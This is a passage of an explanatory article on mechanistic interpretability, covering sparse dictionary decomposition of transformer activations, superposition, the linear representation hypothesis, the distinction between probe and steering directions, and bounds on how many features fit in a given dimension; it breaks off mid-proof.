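# Decomposing transformer activations into sparse linear features, and the linearity assumptions behind it

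## What does it mean to write an activation as a sum of features?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to predict the next word. Training shapes these lists, and a single number in one rarely has a meaning that a person can name. In sparse feature decomposition, researchers try to make activations readable by writing each one as a sum of a few vectors from a large fixed collection, called a dictionary. Each vector is meant to stand for one property of the text, such as being about cats. The dictionary usually holds more vectors than an activation has numbers.

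The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research concerned with reverse-engineering the computations inside trained networks. Neurons have often been a disappointing unit of analysis, for reasons explained below, even though they seem like the obvious choice.

### Inside a transformer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called the token's embedding. From then on, it keeps a running vector of d numbers at each token position, and a stack of layers updates these vectors in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts each running vector into a score for every possible next token.

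Both parts of a layer take their input from the running vector through a linear map and add their output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and point out that it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Its width d runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with the small models Pythia-70M (d = 512) and Pythia-410M (d = 1,024) in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

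Each neuron in an MLP takes a weighted sum of the stream's d numbers, passes it through a non-linear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. An MLP typically has 4d neurons, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100d neurons have added something to a stream with only d dimensions.

The choice of axes for the residual stream is arbitrary. If we rotated them and adjusted every weight matrix to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The neuron axes in an MLP are not arbitrary, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. We use "activation" to mean the vector that a layer holds at one token position. This is usually the residual stream, but the same methods apply to the vector of neuron values inside an MLP.

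### Bases and overcomplete sets

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For vectors of length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero when they are perpendicular. The span of a set of vectors is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding them. A basis is a set of vectors that spans the whole space and contains no redundant vectors. In d dimensions, a basis has d vectors, and every vector in the space can be written as a weighted sum of them with exactly one choice of coefficients.

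If the vectors in a basis are perpendicular and have length one, each coefficient of a vector is its inner product with the matching basis vector. This is not true of a skewed basis. *A Short Course on Frame Theory* (Morgenshtern and Bölcskei, 2011) gives the example of the basis (1, 0) and (1/√2, 1/√2). A vector's coefficients in this basis are its inner products with two other vectors, (1, −1) and (0, √2). So even in a basis, which has no redundant vectors, the vector a coefficient multiplies can differ from the vector used to compute it.

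Adding another vector to a basis makes the set overcomplete; mathematicians also call such a set a frame. Morgenshtern and Bölcskei's example is (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), where the third vector equals the first minus the second. Any vector in the plane can then be written with infinitely many different sets of coefficients. For example, (3, 1) is three times the first vector plus the second, and also twice the first plus twice the second plus the third.

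### The equation

The decomposition assumes that every activation h has the form

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ + e

Here a₁ to aₘ are the dictionary's vectors. Each has d numbers and is the same for every text, while the coefficients z₁ to zₘ change from token to token. The error e should be small. There are more vectors than dimensions (m > d), but at any one token at most k coefficients are non-zero, with k much smaller than m. The list of coefficients is the sparse code of h, and the set of features with non-zero coefficients is its support.

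A feature is a property of the input with a numerical value, such as how much the text is about cats. Its direction aᵢ is the vector that the feature adds to the activation when it is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that features are almost certainly non-linear functions of the text. Working out whether a paragraph is about cats may take many layers, but only the final step, from feature values to activation, has to be a weighted sum.

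The term "feature" is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors considered three definitions. "Any function of the input" is too loose, because it would count mixtures such as "cat plus car" as features just as readily as "cat". "Any property that humans understand" is too narrow, because a network that predicts protein structures might use a chemical regularity that no one has noticed. They settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

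Any set of vectors that spans the activation space can reconstruct any activation exactly, so the equation alone is a weak claim. The stronger claim is that each activation needs only a few features, and that each feature's coefficient tracks one property of the input.

### Three directions in a plane

A case with d = 2 and m = 3 shows what the restrictions on the coefficients achieve. Take three vectors of length one, 120 degrees apart:

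a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Engineers call this set the Mercedes-Benz frame, after the car's badge. Suppose a text has feature 1 with value 2 and feature 2 with value 1, but does not have feature 3. With no error term, the activation is h = 2a₁ + a₂ = (3/2, √3/2).

Someone who sees only h must work backwards. The three vectors add up to zero, so adding the same number t to all three coefficients leaves h unchanged, and every list of the form (2 + t, 1 + t, t) is a correct way to write it. Now demand sparsity, with at most two non-zero coefficients. Then t has to cancel one of the three entries, which leaves three lists:

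| t | Coefficient of a₁ | Coefficient of a₂ | Coefficient of a₃ | All non-negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | no |
| −2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | no |

Only the true list has no negative entry. The same holds for any vector that does not lie along one of the three lines, because the three directions divide the plane into three wedges, and the vector's two features are the edges of the wedge that contains it.

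Both conditions are necessary here. If coefficients can be negative, sparsity leaves three answers, each with a different set of features present. Requiring only non-negativity leaves infinitely many answers, such as (7, 6, 5), which comes from t = 5. Ramamurthy, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2013), in *Recovering Non-negative and Combined Sparse Representations*, derived conditions under which non-negativity is enough by itself, but a set of vectors that sums to zero cannot meet them. Non-negativity also suits many features. For example, a text can be more or less about cats, but a negative amount of that feature has no obvious meaning.

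Reading each feature off by taking the inner product of h with its direction can give the wrong value. Here the three readings are 3/2, 0 and −3/2. Feature 2 has value 1, but its reading is zero because a₁ and a₂ have an inner product of −1/2, so two units of feature 1 cancel one unit of feature 2. This false signal from one feature in the reading of another is called interference.

Worse, the readings still pass an obvious check. Multiplying each direction by its reading and adding the results gives exactly 3/2 times h. *Vector Space and Matrix Methods in Signal and System Theory* (2019) gives the same constant for three such vectors in a plane. Dividing the readings by 3/2 yields the coefficients 1, 0 and −1, the second row of the table. These coefficients rebuild the activation exactly but are wrong about what the text contains.

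### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A dictionary would be unnecessary if each neuron responded to only one property. Some neurons in image networks come close to this, such as those that detect curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on both "poetry" and "dice". Elhage, Hume and their co-authors wrote in 2022 that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in language models, but this has since been disputed.

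Their proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions, along directions that cannot all be perpendicular. Some neurons must then take part in more than one feature. Formally, if W is the matrix whose columns are the m feature directions, the representation is in superposition when WᵀW has no inverse, which is always true when m exceeds d.

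Such crowding reduces accuracy through interference, but only slightly if features are sparse, because two features that are seldom active together seldom interfere. To test this idea, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them using a ReLU. When the features were nearly always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition*, a September 2026 study of the same kind of network, notes that directions can stay perpendicular until the represented features outnumber the dimensions, after which they have to overlap.

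The experiment shows that superposition can arise in ordinary training. The paper said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition on their own, because they can occur without it. In a layer with two neurons, for example, two features can have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there is a dimension for each feature. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, as in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

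### From word vectors and images to transformers

The additive idea is older than transformers. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) traces it to a principle Smolensky stated in 1990, that the representation of "A and B" is the sum of the representations of A and of B. The paper also tests the idea on a modern image network, where the activation for a picture of an elephant plus the activation for a picture of a pink ball comes close to the activation for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the sums of activations matched significantly better than a baseline, while sums of the raw pixels did not.

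The best-known evidence came from models that assign each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is very close to the vector for "queen". They also wrote 8,000 grammatical analogies of the type "good is to better as rough is to what?" and took the word nearest to the computed point as the answer. With their best vectors, this method answered 39.6 percent correctly, while guessing would get a small fraction of one percent. The offset for each relation is therefore roughly constant, but not constant enough to answer most of the questions.

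Sparse codes came from the study of vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, modelled small patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns. Their procedure penalised both error in the rebuilt patch and activity spread over many coefficients. The resulting patterns were small oriented edges at different scales, much like the stimuli that excite simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. Principal component analysis, which requires perpendicular patterns, did not produce such edges. They also ran the procedure on artificial images built from known parts, and it recovered the parts even when these were not perpendicular. The nature-photograph dictionary had 192 patterns for patches of 256 pixels. Overcomplete dictionaries, which have more patterns than pixels, became a main focus of their follow-up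 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) combined the two lines of work in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. They argued that the vector of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is a weighted sum of the vectors its senses (clothing, a drawn match) would have if each were a separate word, with larger weights for more frequent senses. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words, retrained the vectors, and compared the new vectors with the predicted sums. For one standard kind of word vector, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000. The vector for "tie" alone can be split in infinitely many ways, so Arora and colleagues required all words to share about 2,000 directions, with each word using only a few. This is the equation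 given above.

A word vector blends all the uses of a word, while a transformer's activation represents one occurrence in one sentence. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) moved from word vectors to activations by fitting a single overcomplete dictionary, with non-negative coefficients, to the activations from all layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. One of the dictionary's directions came to mark "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". Its coefficient did not distinguish the verb from other uses of the word at the input, but nearly separated them by layer 4. A simple classifier that used only this coefficient scored 96.5 on F1, a standard accuracy measure, about the same as the 96.3 of a BERT model trained for the task. The result is striking, but it covers only one word, which was chosen as an illustration.

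In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues learned their dictionaries with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a sparse code. One direction they found is active almost only at apostrophes, and removing it from the stream mainly lowers the model's score for a following "s". To judge many directions at once, they had a language model describe each direction in words and then predict its coefficients from the description. For the first five directions in one dictionary, the correlations between predicted and actual coefficients ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. On average, the learned directions scored better than the stream's own coordinates, random directions or principal components, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost vanished by the last. They could not tell whether the autoencoders or the automated scoring caused this decline.

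## What exactly is assumed to be linear?

Writing activations as weighted sums of feature directions involves an assumption about how networks store information, usually called the linear representation hypothesis. The term became popular recently. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found 13 new papers using it in 2022 and 2023 combined, and 447 in 2025. They trace the rise to toy-model work by Elhage and colleagues, who hypothesized that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space.

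That sentence bundles together at least seven claims, and a network could satisfy some of them while violating others.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Contributions add: two features together shift the activation by the sum of their separate shifts | A pair of features whose joint shift differs from that sum |
| Intensity is length: doubling a feature's value doubles its vector | A feature whose vector turns, or stops growing, as its value rises |
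| Each feature has one dimension | A feature whose values need a plane or a larger space |
| An inner product with one fixed vector reads the feature | A feature that a non-linear method can recover and no fixed vector can |
| Adding the feature's direction changes the model's behaviour to match | A direction that predicts the feature but has no effect, or the wrong effect, when someone adds it |
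| A direction keeps its meaning in every context | A direction that tracks the feature in some texts and something else in others |
| All of the activation is like this | A part of the activation that the model uses and that no sum of feature directions captures |

### How the claims fare

The binding problem, which is how to represent which attribute belongs to which object, poses a difficulty for additivity despite supporting results such as the elephant and the pink ball. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a blue triangle and a red square. If the activation is the sum of the vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", it is identical to the activation for a blue square and a red triangle. A network that distinguishes the two must do more than add those four vectors. It might have extra features, such as "blue triangle", whose vectors also add. Because a defender of additivity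 can always propose another such feature, the claim is testable only for a list of features fixed in advance.

If additivity also holds when we add a feature to itself, doubling the feature's value must double its vector. Klindt and colleagues note that for continuous maps, multiplying the value by any number then multiplies the vector by the same number. This rule doesn't hold in all networks. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Csordás and colleagues in which GRUs, an older type of recurrent network, stored a token's position in concentric layers, so that a vector's length marked position rather than intensity.

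The assumption that each feature is one-dimensional can be dropped without giving up the other linearity assumptions. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that linearity does not require one-dimensional features. A feature that occupies a plane can still be added to others and read with two inner products.

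When a fixed vector fails to read a feature, the experimenter may have chosen the wrong feature. In 2023 Nanda and co-workers studied a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. As Lee and colleagues recount, linear readouts for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. Readouts for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99 percent in a middle layer. The players alternate, so a direction that always means "mine" picks out black stones at one move and white stones at the next. To a researcher who had labelled it "black", its meaning would seem to flip every turn.

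Other evidence on whether directions stay constant across contexts is partial. Klindt and colleagues found that in an image network the vector for "pink ball" minus "ball" roughly turns "elephant" into "pink elephant", but this is a single example. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) covers 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three models and reports stable linear representations. Language is a fairly easy case, because it usually stays the same for a whole passage. Results from word vectors are a reason for caution, since one standard set, GloVe, solved 75 percent of the analogies in an early test but under 30 percent in a larger and more varied one.

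Being able to read information from an activation also doesn't show that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish how a representation forms (text to activation) from how the model uses it (activation to output). Readouts test the first, but testing the second requires an intervention, such as adding a vector to the activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

### All features, or some?

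Lee and colleagues describe how Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that the usual wording covers both a strong and a weak hypothesis. The strong hypothesis is that all features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak one is that some are.

One counterexample refutes the strong hypothesis, and the circle of weekdays is one if "direction" means a single dimension. The weak hypothesis has plenty of support. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it steered the model's text towards the bridge. But the weak hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, because it covers only "some" features, and its defenders can say that any counterexample isn't one of them. The difference between the hypotheses matters to anyone who hopes to make a model safe by listing its features and checking each one, because thousands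 of confirmed directions would support the weak hypothesis without showing that the list is complete.

Lee and colleagues propose replacing both with a claim about one case at a time, where a case consists of a model, a layer, a feature, a distribution of texts and an error tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented if, for some matrix W and vector b, Wh + b predicts the feature from the activation h with an average error of at most ε. The model uses the representation if a specified intervention on h produces the corresponding change in output.

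Such a claim is an improvement because it can be shown to be false. It is also less general, since success in one model or layer does not guarantee success in another. The first half of the definition concerns only reading a feature from the activations, so a feature could pass the test even in a network whose activations are not sums of feature directions.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

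Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give writing and reading separate definitions. Linear representation means that the activation is

f = Az

which is the first section's equation without the error term, with the feature directions as the columns of the matrix A. Linear accessibility means that every feature i also has a readout direction bᵢ, the same for all texts, whose inner product with f is within ε of the true value zᵢ.

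Substituting the formula for f gives the estimate of feature i:

ẑᵢ = bᵢ·f = Σⱼ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

For the estimate to be right, bᵢ·aᵢ should be close to 1. Every other term, zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), is interference from another feature, which raises the estimate if positive and lowers it if negative. So each feature's readout direction should be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, though the feature directions need not be perpendicular to one another.

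Take two features in a plane, with these directions:

a_cat = (1, 0), a_happy = (0.6, 0.8)

b_cat = (1, −0.75), b_happy = (0, 1.25)

The feature directions a_cat and a_happy overlap, with an inner product of 0.6. But each readout has an inner product of 1 with its own feature direction and 0 with the other. For example, b_cat·a_happy = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The last column of the table shows the result of using a_cat instead of b_cat as the readout.

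| Cat value, happy value | Activation | Reading with b_cat | Reading with b_happy | Reading with a_cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2, 1 | (2.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |

The proper readouts are exact for every text. Using a_cat as the readout instead makes a happy text with no cats appear to have a cat value of 0.6.

The readouts can be exact here because there are only as many features as dimensions. Suppose the network adds a third feature, "is a question", with direction (0, 1). To stay exact, the cat readout would have to be perpendicular to both a_happy and (0, 1), but only the zero vector is, and its output is always zero. Linear representation still holds, and if each text has just one of the three features, with a positive value, a non-linear rule can recover it perfectly by checking which of the three directions the activation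 lies along.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", as if accessibility followed from linear representation. Garg and colleagues prove that accessibility is the more demanding condition. Even with some error allowed, the number of dimensions it requires grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, while the number required for non-linear recovery grows only roughly in proportion to the number of active features.

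They also show that linear representation and access alone don't require feature directions to be nearly perpendicular. Their example uses a large set of nearly perpendicular unit vectors, with one vector cᵢ for each feature and two spare vectors a* and b*. Feature i has the direction aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a* and the readout bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b*. The added parts barely affect the inner product of bᵢ with aⱼ, because a* and b* are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every cᵢ, so the readouts still work as long as few features are active. Yet any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and a feature's direction has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own readout. If all the vectors must have a length close to 1, the feature directions do have to be nearly perpendicular, because accurate readings then require each readout to line up with its feature direction.

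### Probes, steering vectors and autoencoder weights

Interpretability researchers regularly use both kinds of direction. A linear probe is a readout direction fitted to labelled activations. Researchers add a steering vector to activations to change the model's behaviour, so the vector should be a feature direction. The two are easy to confuse because both are lists of d numbers.

In the example above, adding a_cat to an activation raises the cat value by 1 and doesn't change the happy value. Adding the probe b_cat raises the cat value by about 1.56 and lowers the happy value by about 0.94. Someone who steered with the probe would get text that is more about cats but less happy, and might wrongly conclude that the model associates cats with sadness.

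Yao and colleagues explain the difference through changes of coordinates. Suppose we double the second coordinate of every activation and adjust the later weights to compensate. The feature direction a_happy stretches to (0.6, 1.6), and the readout direction b_cat has to shrink to (1, −0.375) to keep the readings the same. The cosine between a_cat and a_happy falls from 0.6 to about 0.35, although the network's computation hasn't changed. Ordinary attention allows such changes because its scores depend only on inner products between "query" and "key" vectors, so we can stretch one set if we shrink the other to match. The cosine between two keys therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, even when the model computes the same thing.

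They prove that no rule can convert readout directions into feature directions consistently under all such changes, except the useless rule that sends everything to zero. A conversion requires choosing an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Many studies make this choice without stating it. For instance, in 2024 Bhalla and colleagues used probe weights as steering vectors and compared the two by cosine. Such a comparison can be meaningful, but only relative to the ordinary Euclidean inner product, and researchers need to justify that choice.

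The direction researchers estimate for a feature can also include other features that correlate with it. A common steering vector is the average activation over texts with a feature minus the average over texts without it. Under linear representation, this difference equals the feature's direction plus a multiple of the direction of every other feature whose average value differs between the two groups. If the cat texts have a cat value of 1 and are on average half a unit happier than the other texts, the result is a_cat + 0.5a_happy = (1.3, 0.4). Similarly, if the French texts in a dataset are mostly about men, a probe for French may partly detect whether a text is about men.

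A sparse autoencoder contains both kinds of vector: its encoder weights are readout directions and its decoder weights are feature directions. The encoder takes the inner product of the activation with one vector per latent, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. The decoder multiplies each result by a second vector and adds up the products. Garg and colleagues say that researchers have been confused about which set holds the "true" features, because the two often differ. They should differ whenever features overlap, as in the example, so a mismatch doesn't indicate that training failed. The decoder vector is the one to use for steering, and the encoder vector shows what makes the latent active.

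### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes an inner product for this conversion at the last step of a language model. At that step, the model has a vector γ(y) for each word y in the vocabulary, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the final activation. The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is therefore λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If γ(queen) − γ(king) points in the same direction as γ(woman) − γ(man) and the differences for all similar pairs, that direction is a readout for the concept male-to-female.

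The matching feature direction is the difference between the activations for two contexts, "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", provided that the change affects only the odds of gender. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and the choice between English and French can. They prove that a concept's feature direction has a positive inner product with its own readout and a zero inner product with the readouts of causally separable concepts, the same pattern as in the cat and happy vectors.

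Training does not determine the angles between readouts. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix and every λ by the transpose of its inverse changes the angles but leaves all the probabilities the same. Park and colleagues therefore look for a causal inner product uᵀMv, with the matrix M chosen so that the readouts of separable concepts are perpendicular. If there are enough separable concepts to form a basis, multiplying a readout by M gives its feature direction. For the cat and happy vectors, M has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). It turns b_cat into a_cat and b_happy into a_happy, and the two readouts are perpendicular under uᵀMv.

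No one has a full list of concepts for a real model, so the paper estimates M from the vocabulary. It assumes that the values of two separable concepts are independent for a word picked at random. Under that assumption, one possible M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the γ vectors. Other choices of M are also possible, forming a family with d free parameters, and the paper acknowledges that it picks this one for convenience.

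The experiments tested 27 concepts, such as verb forms, plurals and pairs of languages, in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's average direction much better than differences between random words did. Most concept directions were nearly perpendicular to one another under the estimated inner product. The readout for French-to-Spanish separated Wikipedia passages in the two languages. After "Long live the", the model's top next word was "king". Adding enough of the male-to-female direction made "queen" the top word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

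A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to features with no natural opposite, such as being an animal, and estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the follow-up's findings about perpendicular directions are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that is typically about 1/64 in absolute value. A longer version of the critique reports that random, untrained word vectors show the same geometry after whitening, the rescaling that the covariance-based inner product performs.

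This is a strong objection to treating perpendicularity as evidence of learned structure. It also applies to *When Language Representations Interact*, where languages come out as largely separable under this inner product. But it does not explain why "queen" minus "king" lines up with "woman" minus "man", since random differences would be nearly perpendicular. The steering result adds little evidence beyond that alignment. At the last layer, only the softmax lies between the activation and the output, so adding a vector changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by the inner product of that vector with the difference between the two words' vectors.

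Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers to future work, and sparse autoencoders are mostly of interest there.

### Why would training produce linear structure?

Elhage and colleagues argued that the architecture favors linear features, because a neuron's weighted sum can pick one out in a single step, while a non-linear code would take more steps to undo. This is a good reason to expect linear access, at least for features that the next layer uses immediately. It is a weaker reason to expect activations to be sums, because a network might arrange its features in a subtler way that still permits linear access. Garg and colleagues list that possibility as an open question. They also note that a layer can take only as many inner products as it has neurons, so it cannot extract every stored feature individually.

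Klindt and colleagues appeal to a theorem that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a network that classifies images as well as possible must represent the underlying variables up to a linear map. But the theorem assumes that the representation has as many dimensions as there are variables, which excludes superposition.

For language models, the most detailed argument comes from Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They treat each word as a list of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal, but not its gender. The model learns a vector for every context and every word, and predicts the next word from the inner products between the context's vector and the word vectors.

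In a context that leaves gender open, the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is the inner product of the context vector with the difference between the two word vectors. The same holds for "woman" against "man". If the odds are equal for both pairs in every such context, the two differences have the same inner product with every such context vector, so they are identical within the space that those context vectors span. This condition holds if concepts are statistically independent, which they often are not in real text. Jiang and colleagues themselves call it stringent.

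Their other argument concerns gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its error. In a context that settles gender, the word of the wrong gender should have a probability near zero, and the model can only approach zero by continuing to increase an inner product. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on this kind of problem turns the weights towards the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The two classes of context are the same for every gender pair, so the differences between the paired words all turn towards the same direction. The proof covers a simplified problem with two contexts per concept and fixed context vectors. If the context vectors are also trained, and all vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, feature directions and readout directions also converge on each other.

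In simulations with three to seven concepts and an equal number of dimensions, the average cosine similarity between vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97. The cosines were much lower in LLaMA-2, but the activation difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence still aligned better with the matching word differences than with most unrelated ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that natural language is messier than their model, and that some concepts may need more than one dimension.

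The simulated models assign each context a vector from a lookup table, so they contain no layers, and the theorems apply only to the activation just before the output. Lee and colleagues point out that much of the evidence does not fit a theory of linearity at the last layer, and they list the mismatch as an open problem. In a 2025 comparison that covered refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and other traits, probing and steering worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. Several of the clearest non-linear representations, such as spirals for numbers, come from the last layer, where the theory predicts linearity.

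How often facts appear in the training data may partly explain why some relations are linear and others are not. Merullo and colleagues tested in 2025 whether a single linear map could take a model's intermediate activation for a subject to its final activation for a related object, such as from a country to its capital. According to Lee and colleagues, such maps tended to exist when the subject and object often occurred together in the training text, and to fail when they rarely did, as with companies and their chief executives. This is a correlation, and no one has yet established whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linearity.

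## How many features fit in a space of a given dimension?

A model that tolerated no interference could store at most d features in d dimensions. If interference is allowed, the limit depends on what counts as storing a feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that bounds that seem to conflict often differ in the readout method they allow, the distribution of feature values they assume, or the error they permit.

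In the smallest case, two independent features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so the activation is z₁ − z₂. The best linear readout of either feature leaves half of its variance unexplained. Applying a ReLU to the activation gives z₁ exactly whenever feature 2 is absent, and applying it to the negated activation gives z₂ exactly whenever feature 1 is absent. Errors occur only when both features are active, so the share of variance that the ReLU readout leaves unexplained shrinks to zero as the features become rarer.

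### The toy-model experiments

Elhage and colleagues trained the five-feature network described earlier, along with others, in 2022 to study this trade-off. In their artificial data, each of m features was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the feature values z into d numbers, h = Wz, and rebuilt them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of constants called biases. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on more important features. A comparison network had no ReLU.

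With 20 features and five dimensions, the network without a ReLU stored the five most important features and dropped the rest, no matter how sparse the data was. The ReLU network again went from dropping features to overlapping them as the data became sparser. The less important features shared dimensions first, and at high sparsity even the most important features shared them.

The error formula explains the difference. When exactly one feature is active, with value 1, the total error over all the possible choices of that feature is

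Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|aᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(aᵢ·aⱼ + bⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and aᵢ its direction. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, while the right-hand sum is the price of overlap. Without the ReLU, overlaps of either sign cost something, and representing more features than dimensions is never worth the price. With it, negative overlaps are free, and a slightly negative bias makes small positive ones free too. These savings are less reliable when several features are active at once.

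To study the geometry, Elhage and colleagues used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies:

Dᵢ = |aᵢ|² / Σⱼ(âᵢ·aⱼ)²

where âᵢ is aᵢ rescaled to length one. A feature perpendicular to all others has D = 1, and each member of an opposite pair has D = 1/2. In the Mercedes-Benz frame, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, so each feature has D = 2/3.

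The measured values clustered at a few such fractions as sparsity varied. Besides pairs and triangles, the network formed tetrahedra (3/4), pentagons (2/5) and square antiprisms (3/8), which are cubes with one face twisted by 45 degrees. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. The network placed separate shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its own shape.

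Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated parts of the work. Redwood's team found that the conditions for superposition changed considerably with the activation function. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the tidy geometry was partly specific to their set-up. Results for 400 interchangeable features in 30 dimensions are also a poor guide to how many features fit in the thousands of dimensions of a language model, so we need theorems to answer that question.

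### Recovery by any method

Suppose activations are exact sums of feature directions, at most k of the m features are active at once, and we may use any method to recover them. This is the setting of compressed sensing, which Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho founded in the mid-2000s. Their results show that a dimension d of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover every such sparse code exactly. Among all the codes that would rebuild the activation, the decoder picks the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values.

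The formula is plausible because there are very roughly (m/k)ᵏ ways to choose k features out of m, so identifying the right choice takes about k log(m/k) units of information. In principle fewer dimensions could suffice, because a single real number can hold unlimited digits. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of storing the k coefficients next to the index numbers of their features, which takes a number of dimensions proportional to k. But a small error in an index number would then point to a completely different feature. If small errors in the activation must cause only small errors in the code, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are necessary as well as sufficient.

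If the number of active features k is fixed, the total number of features m can grow exponentially with the dimension d. Elhage and colleagues warned against overinterpreting this. In their toy model every feature has the same fixed chance p of being active, so a larger dictionary also means more active features, with k about equal to pm. The required d is then of order m·p·log(1/p), so m grows only in proportion to d. Language probably lies between these cases. A model that learns about thousands of obscure people gains thousands of features, but hardly any text mentions more than a few of those people.

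### Linear readouts that must work for every input

Compressed sensing uses a powerful decoder to recover features, but a neuron begins with a single inner product. A feature is linearly accessible to within ε if an inner product can recover its value with at most that error. Garg and colleagues proved that order k² log m dimensions are enough to make all m features linearly accessible on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1, and that at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions are necessary.

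The proof that k² log m is enough uses random directions. Give each feature a direction whose d entries are +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by coin flips, and use the same direction as its readout. Every direction has length one. The inner product of two of them is an average of d random signs, and a standard inequality limits the probability that its size exceeds μ to 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is below m²exp(−dμ²/2). This is at most δ if

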